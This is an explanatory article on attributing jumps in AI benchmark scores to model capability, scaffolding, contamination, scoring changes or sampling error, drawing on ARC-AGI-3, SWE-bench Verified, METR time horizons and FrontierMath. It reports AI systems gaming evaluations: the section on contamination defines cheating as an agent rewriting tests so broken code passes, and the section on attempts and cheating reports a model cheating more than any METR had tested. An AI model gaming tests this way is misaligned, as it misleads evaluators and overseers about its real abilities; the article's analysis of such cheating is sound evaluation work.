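# Attributing jumps in AI benchmark scores to capability, scaffolding or contamination when forecasting

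## What goes into a benchmark score and what a forecaster wants from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and a system's score is the share it fixes well enough to pass a suite of tests. Forecasters plot such scores against time and extend the line to estimate when AI systems will manage some kind of work. Scores often rise because models become more capable, as this method assumes, but they can also rise because somebody wrote better software around the model, because test questions got into the training data, or because the test itself changed. A forecaster who mistakes one of these causes for another will usually get the date wrong.

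One jump from 2026 allows nearly all of these readings. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. The April revision of ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best system at the March release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put the best launch score at 0.37%, under an earlier version of the scoring rule. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.9% for OpenAI's newest model, with different software around it. The two scores alone cannot show whether models learned to explore unfamiliar worlds in six months, whether the new software produced most of the gain, or whether practice on similar games did, which was possible because 25 of the games were public from the start.

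### The inputs to a score

The obvious input to a benchmark score is the model. Its capability is what it can do on unseen tasks of a given type under stated conditions, such as fixing 60% of unfamiliar bug reports with a plain set of tools and two million tokens per report (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). "Fixes 60% of bug reports" would not fully describe the capability, because it leaves out the conditions.

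Those conditions include the scaffold (often called a harness), which is the software that manages the model's memory, tools, prompts and attempts, and the inference budget, which is how many tokens or attempts, or how much time or money, the system may use on a task during the test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, with a deliberately simple scaffold of two command shells and a file editor, and a budget of 50 messages and two million tokens. The model solved around 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The gap of about 29 points reflects a difference in elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model to perform at its best in a test. Some of the gap came from larger inference budgets and built-in knowledge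 of the benchmark, which leading scaffolds tend to have in addition to better software.

The task set can also differ between two scores reported under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that scored 70% on 477 problems would have solved 334 of them. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it could solve.

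The same performance can get very different scores under different scoring rules. ARC-AGI-3 divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the system takes, then squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions to complete a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. It would score 10% without the squaring, and 100% if the rule counted only whether it completed the level.

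The last input is earlier exposure, meaning that the model was trained on, or can find during the test, material relevant to the items. Exposure takes several forms, which the literature does not always distinguish.

### Contamination and its neighbours

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. In the simplest case, a developer's web crawler collects a page containing the answer key as training data. Epoch AI describes the second kind, in which an agent with web search finds the original dataset or a site that hosts part of a problem.

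In soft contamination, a model trains on items that match test items in content but not in wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a set of short programming problems. One problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The public training data of the model Olmo 3 includes a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. A search for copied text would not connect the two, but a model that has learned the function in the training data can solve the test problem.

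Training on the test task is broader still. It means training on the kind of task the benchmark contains without using its actual items, as a student works through practice papers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) says that this is not malpractice, unlike training on test data. It still confounds comparisons, because one developer may have done a lot of it and another none.

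Cheating means raising a score by exploiting the test environment or breaking the task's rules. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes. People call this reward hacking when training has rewarded it. Cheating and contamination can overlap, as when an agent breaks the rules by looking up the answer.

A gain from ordinary contamination would disappear if the same model were retested on newly written items of the same kind, because it could not have trained on their answers. A gain from soft contamination might well survive. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the other half as well. Accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat, but this was a weak control because Olmo 3 scored near chance on it. A gain from training on the test task would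 also survive, because practice on a kind of problem helps with new problems of that kind. A gain from cheating would persist until someone fixed the flaw in the environment that allowed it.

For this reason benchmark builders keep a held-out set, test items that they withhold from developers and from public data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated querying as one way these items can be compromised without entering the training data, because a developer learns about the set from the scores. If a developer tries a hundred variants and keeps the best, some of that variant's lead is luck with those particular items.

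### A simple model of success on an item

To say how much each input contributed, one needs a scale on which contributions add up. Percentages are a poor one. The usual choice is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

Probabilities of 50%, 69% and 95% have logits of 0, 0.8 and about 2.9.

An item response model, a tool that comes from educational testing, predicts success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the logit of success is ability minus difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split the ability of a coding agent into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold, which gives

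logit p = ability + scaffold effect − difficulty

Suppose a model has ability 1.0, its scaffold adds 0.5, and the item has difficulty 1.5. Ability plus scaffold minus difficulty is 0, so the system succeeds half the time. A better scaffold that adds 1.3 raises the total to 0.8 and the success rate to 69%. A better model with ability 1.8 and the old scaffold would also succeed 69% of the time, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the model or the scaffold improved.

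Ge and colleagues tested whether the two parts can be added by predicting results for model-scaffold pairs left out of the data used to fit their statistical model, though that data included each model and scaffold in other pairs. They measured the chance that the predictions rank a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the parts scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only how often other agents solved each task, and 0.949 for a statistical model fitted to all the data. This is good evidence for adding them, at least on coding benchmarks. Ge and colleagues caution that adding may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

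For items the model has met before, the equation needs one more term:

logit p = ability + scaffold effect − difficulty + exposure

with exposure at zero for an unseen item. Take 100 items on which a model would succeed half the time, and let 30 of them have been in its training data with an exposure effect of 2 logits (an invented figure). It now solves 88% of those 30 and 50% of the rest, for a total of 61.4%. A forecaster who knows nothing of the leak will read this as a gain in ability of nearly half a logit, when there was no gain at all. There is a second cost. In the theoretical model of Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, exposure also drains an item of its power to tell systems apart, so a leaked item inflates the score and carries less information. Soft contamination fits the extra term badly, since the MuSR gain reached items with no duplicate in the training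 set. There the exposure effect belongs to the whole benchmark, where it looks just like ability.

The logit scale also shows why percentage points mislead. Here is what one and the same gain of 0.8 logits does at different starting points, if all items are equally hard:

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 10.5% | 5.5 |
| 20% | 35.7% | 15.7 |
| 50% | 69.0% | 19.0 |
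| 80% | 89.9% | 9.9 |
| 95% | 97.7% | 2.7 |

Someone who looks only at the points will see a breakthrough at 50% and stagnation at 95%, though the improvement is identical. On a 100-item test, 2.7 points is also fewer than three items, a difference that could easily be due to luck. A benchmark whose best scores are this close to the maximum is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading systems. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a rough estimate of the loss of precision, using a toy model in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark determines a system's general capability about five times more precisely than a score of 95%.

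Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which flattens the curve of score against ability. If half the items have difficulty −2 and half +2, a system of ability 0 scores 50% overall, and a gain of 0.8 logits raises its score only to 58.7%. Applying the logit formula to the overall score would give a gain of 0.35 logits, less than half the true size. Epoch AI handles this by giving each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty in the model behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Graded scores such as those of ARC-AGI-3, which measure efficiency rather than success or failure, need even more caution.

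Many forecasts instead measure the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. If next year's system succeeds equally often on four-hour tasks, the horizon has a doubling time of one year. Ge and colleagues cite a finding that item difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Where that holds, each added logit multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so steady progress in logits means exponential growth in the horizon.

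### Two forecasting questions

Forecasters may want a benchmark score to help answer two different questions. The frontier question is what the best available system will be able to do on a given date. It matters to someone worried about misuse or jobs, who does not much care whether the ability comes from the model or the software around it. The fixed-conditions question is how fast models improve when the scaffold and inference budget are held constant. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether training progress is speeding up.

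A forecast for models in a fixed scaffold can differ widely from one for the best public systems. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 54% for models in their own simple scaffold and 87% for the best public systems. The two forecasts are compatible because they cover different setups. The higher one tracks the real frontier, which the lower one does not, but almost every point on its trend line comes from a different scaffold. Epoch AI recommends using a standardised scaffold to compare models and leading commercial products to assess the frontier. ARC Prize similarly now reports both a provider-neutral score, which was 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, and a score with the developer's own memory features.

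A gain from the scaffold therefore counts in full towards the frontier question, provided that the scaffold also works outside the benchmark. Scaffolds don't always transfer to new tasks. ARC Prize Foundation reports that a hand-built scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. For the fixed-conditions question, the forecaster needs to subtract the scaffold gain, or a single burst of software engineering will look like a faster trend in model improvement.

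Contamination counts towards neither. A model that has memorised the answers will not do better on next year's work, whatever software surrounds it. (If the forecast is a bet on the published number itself, contamination does of course help to win the bet. But then it is a forecast about a leaderboard.)

Techniques that start in the scaffold can also become part of the model. ARC Prize Foundation gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first added to GPT-3 through prompting and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. A trend measured under fixed conditions will show such a gain late, when developers train it into the model.

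### Attribution as a counterfactual

To attribute a gain to an input is to claim something about a test that may never have taken place: what the score would have been had only that input changed. Write S(model, scaffold) for the score of a given pair, with the task set, scoring rule and budget held constant. The model's contribution to a jump is then

S(new model, old scaffold) − S(old model, old scaffold)

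and the scaffold's is S(old model, new scaffold) − S(old model, old scaffold). Developers usually publish only the two ends, old with old and new with new. The comparison that spread at Astra's launch was of that kind. It set 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, the two runs used different scaffolds.

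One of the missing runs exists for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The same model scored 38.3% with a scaffold that kept the reasoning and summarised the record, so the scaffold accounts for the 25-point difference. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and changing both settings together leaves their separate effects unknown, but testing the same model with different scaffolds is the right design. The warning about adding also applies here, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained, and a scaffold that discards it may lower their scores more than a rival's.

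To fully separate the model's effect on a score from the scaffold's, evaluators can run every model with every scaffold on the same tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does this with a test framework called Corral, and notes that researchers rarely determine directly how much each contributes.

Other inputs have their own counterfactuals, which take very different amounts of effort to test. A forecaster can isolate the effect of a changed scoring rule by rescoring the old runs, and the effect of a changed task set by comparing both systems on the items they were both tested on. Isolating the effect of a changed scaffold or budget requires new runs. The true counterfactual for contamination is a model trained on the same data without the test items. Outsiders cannot build that model, so they use fresh items of matched difficulty instead. The effect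 of training aimed at the benchmark is even harder to isolate, because the gain persists on fresh items of the same kind and only testing on different tasks can reveal it.

That suggests an order of work. The forecaster first checks whether the two scores are comparable, because if they rest on different items or rules, there may be no jump to explain. The next step is to check the scaffold and the budget, whose effects are often large and can be measured with a rerun. Contamination is third and targeted training is fourth. Finally, the forecaster extrapolates only the part of the gain that bears on the chosen question.

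## Checking that the old and new scores are comparable

Before asking why a score rose, a forecaster should look up how the evaluators produced each number and check that:

1. both systems attempted the same version of the tasks;
2. the evaluators applied the same scoring rule, including any curve they fitted to the results;
3. both systems had the same number of attempts per task;
4. the evaluators treated cheating in the same way;
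5. the difference is larger than sampling error.

If the two scores were produced with different tasks, scoring, number of attempts or treatment of cheating, they aren't comparable until someone rescores or reruns one of the systems. Until then, the forecaster can only estimate a range for the effect of these differences. It makes sense to check for sampling error first, because that requires only the two scores and the number of items.

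### Sampling error

The items in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its builders could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Suppose a system would succeed on a share p of all such tasks. The standard error of its score on n items, which is roughly how far the score typically lands from p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a 50-item test and a success rate of 50%, this comes to √(0.25/50) = 0.071, or about 7 points.

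A jump is the difference between two scores, and both have errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each score, or 10 points. A 10-point jump on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the systems, since two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. To reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the jump would have to be about 20 points, or the test would need about 200 items for a 10-point jump to be enough.

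This calculation is too strict when both systems attempted the same items, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. In that case only the items on which the systems differ matter, so item-by-item results are worth looking for. Suppose the new system solves five items that the old one missed and misses none that the old one solved. If the systems were equally good, each of those items would be equally likely to favor either one, and all five would favor the same system only one time in 16. If the new system instead gains 12 items and loses seven, the net gain is still 10 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time.

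Similar items provide less information about a model's ability than the same number of distinct items. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and publishes the best-known estimates of time horizons, sorts its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks. In METR's statistical model, a family of 16 tasks counts only as much as four standalone tasks.

METR's time-horizon estimates could be off by a factor of about two in either direction, and by more for recent models, according to its note on the limits of the method. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Comparisons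 between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models are tested on the same tasks. Even so, METR says in its note that there is little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The trend across many models is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. METR treats the time people need for each task as known exactly, but it is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task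 length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks.

### A change of tasks: Time Horizon 1.1

METR's January 2026 revision of its test is a good example of how to handle a version change. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 software and research tasks. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. METR says it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

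After the revision, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. A forecaster who saw only these two numbers might conclude that AI progress had sped up by a quarter over the winter. But METR had re-estimated models that already existed, so any change in a model's horizon had to come from the measurement:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
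| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes the line steeper. For example, from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, about 29 months later, the old estimates give a 26-fold increase, or 4.7 doublings, one every 6.2 months. The new estimates give a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, one every 4.9 months.

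That leaves the question of whether the tasks or the infrastructure caused the shift. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of them on the new suite in both as well. For those three, this fills in every combination (horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
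| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The rise in o3's horizon comes from the new tasks, which raise it in either infrastructure. Moving to Inspect lowers it on the old tasks and barely changes it on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changes. METR attributed the changes mainly to the tasks and random noise, with a relatively small share from the infrastructure.

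GPT-4o fits that conclusion less well. Changing either the infrastructure or the tasks alone lowers its time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old tasks in Vivaria than in Inspect, and suspects that they were sensitive to Vivaria's scaffold and prompts. The first GPT-4 is a cleaner test because METR ran it on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI retired it, so the move to Inspect cannot explain its 35% drop.

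METR attributes the change to a slightly different distribution of difficulty in the new tasks. It thinks the new suite is better, so a forecaster can reasonably adopt the new doubling time of 131 days, which brings every extrapolated date forward. But it is a mistake to treat the revision as an event in AI progress. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* came close to this when it presented faster progress as the update's most relevant news. The old data already showed a shorter doubling time since 2024 (109 days) than since 2023 (165 days). In the new data, the figures are 89 and 131 days. The ratio is about two-thirds in both cases, so the revision added almost nothing to the case for a recent acceleration.

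In its revision, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models and had to join its old estimates for the period before 2023 to the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of comparability than it seems, because both versions use the same earliest points.

METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the originals. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A model's horizon could fall on the new tasks simply because they demand more judgment,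 or rise because the old suite had too few long tasks to measure its ability. A forecaster can tell which happened only from models measured on both suites, and should join the two series only at those models.

### A change in the fitted curve

A time horizon is not a raw score. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the notation of logits, the curve is

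logit p = β(ln h − ln t)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026 METR's fit also contained a regularisation term, a penalty meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme. It penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, most of the data lie at task lengths where it usually succeeds, and a flatter curve through those points falls to 50% success at a longer task length. METR corrected the mistake without rerunning any tasks, and reports that this cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate.

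Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's estimated horizon can even fall when its results improve. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the curve shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply. On the original data, other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on unseen task families used a single slope for all models, and METR's figures imply that it would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

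All this matters most near the upper end of the suite, where few tasks constrain the fitted curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite nearly saturated. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, almost entirely because of five machine learning tasks. METR thinks the model is simply good at that type of task, but whatever the reason, a handful of tasks can add or remove most of a doubling in a model's measured horizon.

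### Attempts and cheating

Some leaderboards count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If a system has a 30% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, five attempts will solve 83% of the tasks. In practice, a system tends to fail the same tasks every time, so the real gain is smaller. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same runs would score around 50% if averaged over the attempts, and around 67% if one success were enough to count a task as solved.

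Cheating can have a much larger effect, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. It then estimated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
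| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The top and bottom estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

Discarding attempts in which the model cheated can bias the estimate, because the model did not cheat on a random selection of tasks. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The estimate's upper limit of 11,400 hours, over five years of full-time work, is a sign that the data no longer constrain it. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can obtain a passing mark rather than whether it can do the work. Counting it as failure understates the model's ability whenever it could have solved the task honestly.

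For a comparison with earlier models, 11.3 hours is the figure to use, because METR's standard method treats their cheating as failure too. By that method GPT-5.6 Sol is level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and there is no jump to explain. But METR regards none of the three estimates as robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly from other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is sensible for assessing risk, but it means that a forecaster can't turn round and cite the judgment as fresh evidence for the trend. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

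Two evaluators who both count cheating as failure might still get different scores from the same model. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' wording can affect how often a model cheats. Reviewers can also only exclude the cheating they catch.

### How a scoring rule can make a jump

Even when the scoring rule stays the same, it can turn steady improvement into a jump in the score. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, and errors on different steps are independent, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes 35%, at 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. In this example, a rise in the score from 11% to 60% reflects a rise in per-step reliability from 80% to 95%.

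All-or-nothing scoring also hides how close failed attempts came to passing. METR scores each attempt as pass or fail, and on one machine learning task Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt while Opus 4.6 passed every one. That result could reflect either a breakthrough or a small improvement that crossed the pass mark.

The choice of metric was once central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric caused the sudden jump. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the sharp rise became smooth.

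Their argument explains some jumps but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until the model's general error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when measured with smooth metrics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attributed some of the apparent emergence to how much models had trained on the test task. If the forecast concerns whole tasks, the all-or-nothing score may also be the right one to forecast, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit fails. The smooth measure is still useful because it can show improvement before the all-or-nothing score rises.

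ARC-AGI-3's squared-efficiency rule can make a score jump even when the system completes no more levels than before. A system that completes every level scores about 6% if it takes four times as many actions as the human baseline, 25% if it takes twice as many, and 100% if it matches the baseline. A forecaster interested in whether AI can solve unfamiliar puzzles at all should ask for the completion rate.

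Every benchmark also has a floor and a ceiling. Guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so early progress may not show in the score. A flawed answer key puts the ceiling below 100%. In a note on the limits of its method, METR describes an extreme case in which 2% of the tasks are broken, so a perfect system would level off at 98% and its time horizon at 99% reliability would come out as zero.

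### Corrections to published tests

When evaluators repair such flaws, scores can jump even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose 20 of 100 items have wrong answers in the key, and a system correctly solves 90% of both the sound items and the faulty ones. It scores 72% before the correction and 90% after.

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all the problems in the benchmark and left 43 in the hardest tier, down from 50. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% on the original tier in July 2025 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected tier in September 2026. These scores are not strictly comparable because the set of problems changed.

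Here, though, we can put an upper limit on the correction's effect. A score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three correct answers. If the hardest tier had its full share of errors, 21 of its problems were faulty. Even on the very generous assumption that the 2025 system had really solved all 21 and that all of them stayed in the new set, it would have solved at most 24 of 43 problems, or 56%. That still leaves a gain of more than 40 points, and the true gain is surely much larger. The correction can't explain this jump, although it could easily explain one of 10 points.

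ARC Prize rescored the ARC-AGI-3 launch results using the April 2026 version of the scoring rule instead of the March version. This raised the best score from 0.37% to 0.50% and changed the leader from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Claude Opus 4.6. Plotting the two figures as successive records would show a 35% improvement in a month, though only the scoring had changed. The 0.13-point difference is negligible compared with GPT-6 Astra's scores in September.

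## Measuring what the scaffold adds

Once two scores use the same tasks, scoring rule and number of attempts, the next thing to check is the scaffold. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines this broadly, including even the environment where the agent runs commands and the logic that determines when to call the model again. A developer can change all of this without retraining the model, and the score may change a lot.

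### How a scaffold raises a score

A language model keeps only what the scaffold sends back to it between calls. Reasoning models write out private reasoning before they act, and the scaffold can return that reasoning at the next step or discard it. Suppose a model concludes after ten moves of a puzzle game that the blue tiles are switches. If the scaffold keeps only the list of moves, the model has to reach that conclusion again before every later move, and it will sometimes fail to.

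The record of a long task eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Some scaffolds then drop the oldest entries (truncation), while others have the model write a summary to replace them (compaction). ARC-AGI-3's official scaffold truncates at 175,000 characters. A board of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model can see at most 42 past boards.

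Truncating the history does the most damage when the model can't look up the lost information again. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) showed this with artificial tasks in which the model needs a fact from an early step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna always succeeded when it could see the whole history. With a truncated history, it succeeded in all 200 episodes where it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 where it couldn't, about what it would achieve by guessing among the ten options. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, succeeding 200 times when it could look the fact up and never when it couldn't.

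Code tools let a model test an idea before acting on it. In the grid puzzles of *Continual-ARC* (2026), an agent can write its guess at the rule as a program and run it on the worked examples before it uses up an attempt. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what such tools add with the model held fixed. Their scaffold saves every move and board of an ARC-AGI-3 game to a log file. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2%. In one game, an agent with this scaffold wrote a simulator, replayed the logged moves through it, and revised its theory of the rules after comparing the predicted boards with the real ones.

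A scaffold can also have the model try several times and keep one answer. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs in Fox and colleagues' scaffold, but taking the best run for each game gives 60.1%. That is an upper limit on what selection could achieve, because it uses the official score to pick each run. In practice, a scaffold has to pick without that score, for example by running tests or asking a model to rate the candidates.

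A scaffold can also use extra model calls to plan and review the work. Before each action, Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, makes one call for strategic advice, several to propose actions and several more to rate them, then carries out only the top-rated proposal. Adding components does not always help. In ARC Prize's first milestone contest for ARC-AGI-3, one prize-winning entry had its best run with all its extra components switched off.

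Finally, a scaffold can contain knowledge of the task. WorldModeler, a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, has a prompt of around 600 lines telling the model to build and update a simulator of each game. Fox and colleagues' prompt has about 30 lines. At the extreme, the ARC Prize Foundation published a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, so the model hardly matters.

This can also happen by accident. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a data-extraction benchmark whose scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. Kimi and Claude models both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues then left those steps to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models that had scored almost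 the same now ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

### Removing obstacles and adding help

A better scaffold may raise a score by removing an obstacle that kept the model below its usual performance. Returning a model's own reasoning to it does this, if the model can normally use that reasoning. The old score then understated the model's ability. A better scaffold may instead add help that the model would not otherwise have, such as a list of strategies for puzzle games. In that case, the old score may have been a fair measure of the model, and the new score measures the model together with that help.

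The distinction depends on which conditions count as normal. OpenAI retains its models' reasoning in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so from its point of view a scaffold that discards the reasoning is a handicap. ARC Prize Foundation prefers a plain scaffold because it believes a generally intelligent system should not need special preparation for a new task. A forecaster can avoid the dispute by asking which conditions will apply to the forecast event. For a forecast about commercial coding agents, the relevant settings are the ones those agents use.

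It also matters whether the scaffold is general or works only on the benchmark's own tasks. ARC Prize Foundation tested this before launch. It hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. In this test, Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold from Duke University scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 and 0% on BP35. The Foundation concluded that gains on games the builders had seen do not carry over to new ones.

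The Decoder accordingly described the 97.1% as a result on a known game and the 0% as a result on an unfamiliar one, but neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers built on. By the Foundation's own account, the scaffold seems to have transferred to one new game and not to another. These results still show that scaffold gains can vary widely across tasks, so a gain on a few public tasks is a poor guide to gains on others. They are weak evidence for the stronger claim that scaffolds don't transfer.

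Fox and colleagues, who are also at Duke, provide some evidence on the other side. They compared an ordinary coding agent with and without their log, and found that the log raised scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by an average of 18 points across several models. They then tried the same idea on NetHack, a dungeon game that can run to more than 10,000 moves. Over five successive episodes, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. A scaffold that helps on two benchmarks is less likely to contain the answers to either. (Both are games with long histories, however, which is the kind of task a log should suit.)

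### OpenAI's two-settings experiment

A fair comparison of scaffolds uses the same model, tasks, reasoning setting and inference budget. Even then, the result applies only to that model and those tasks.

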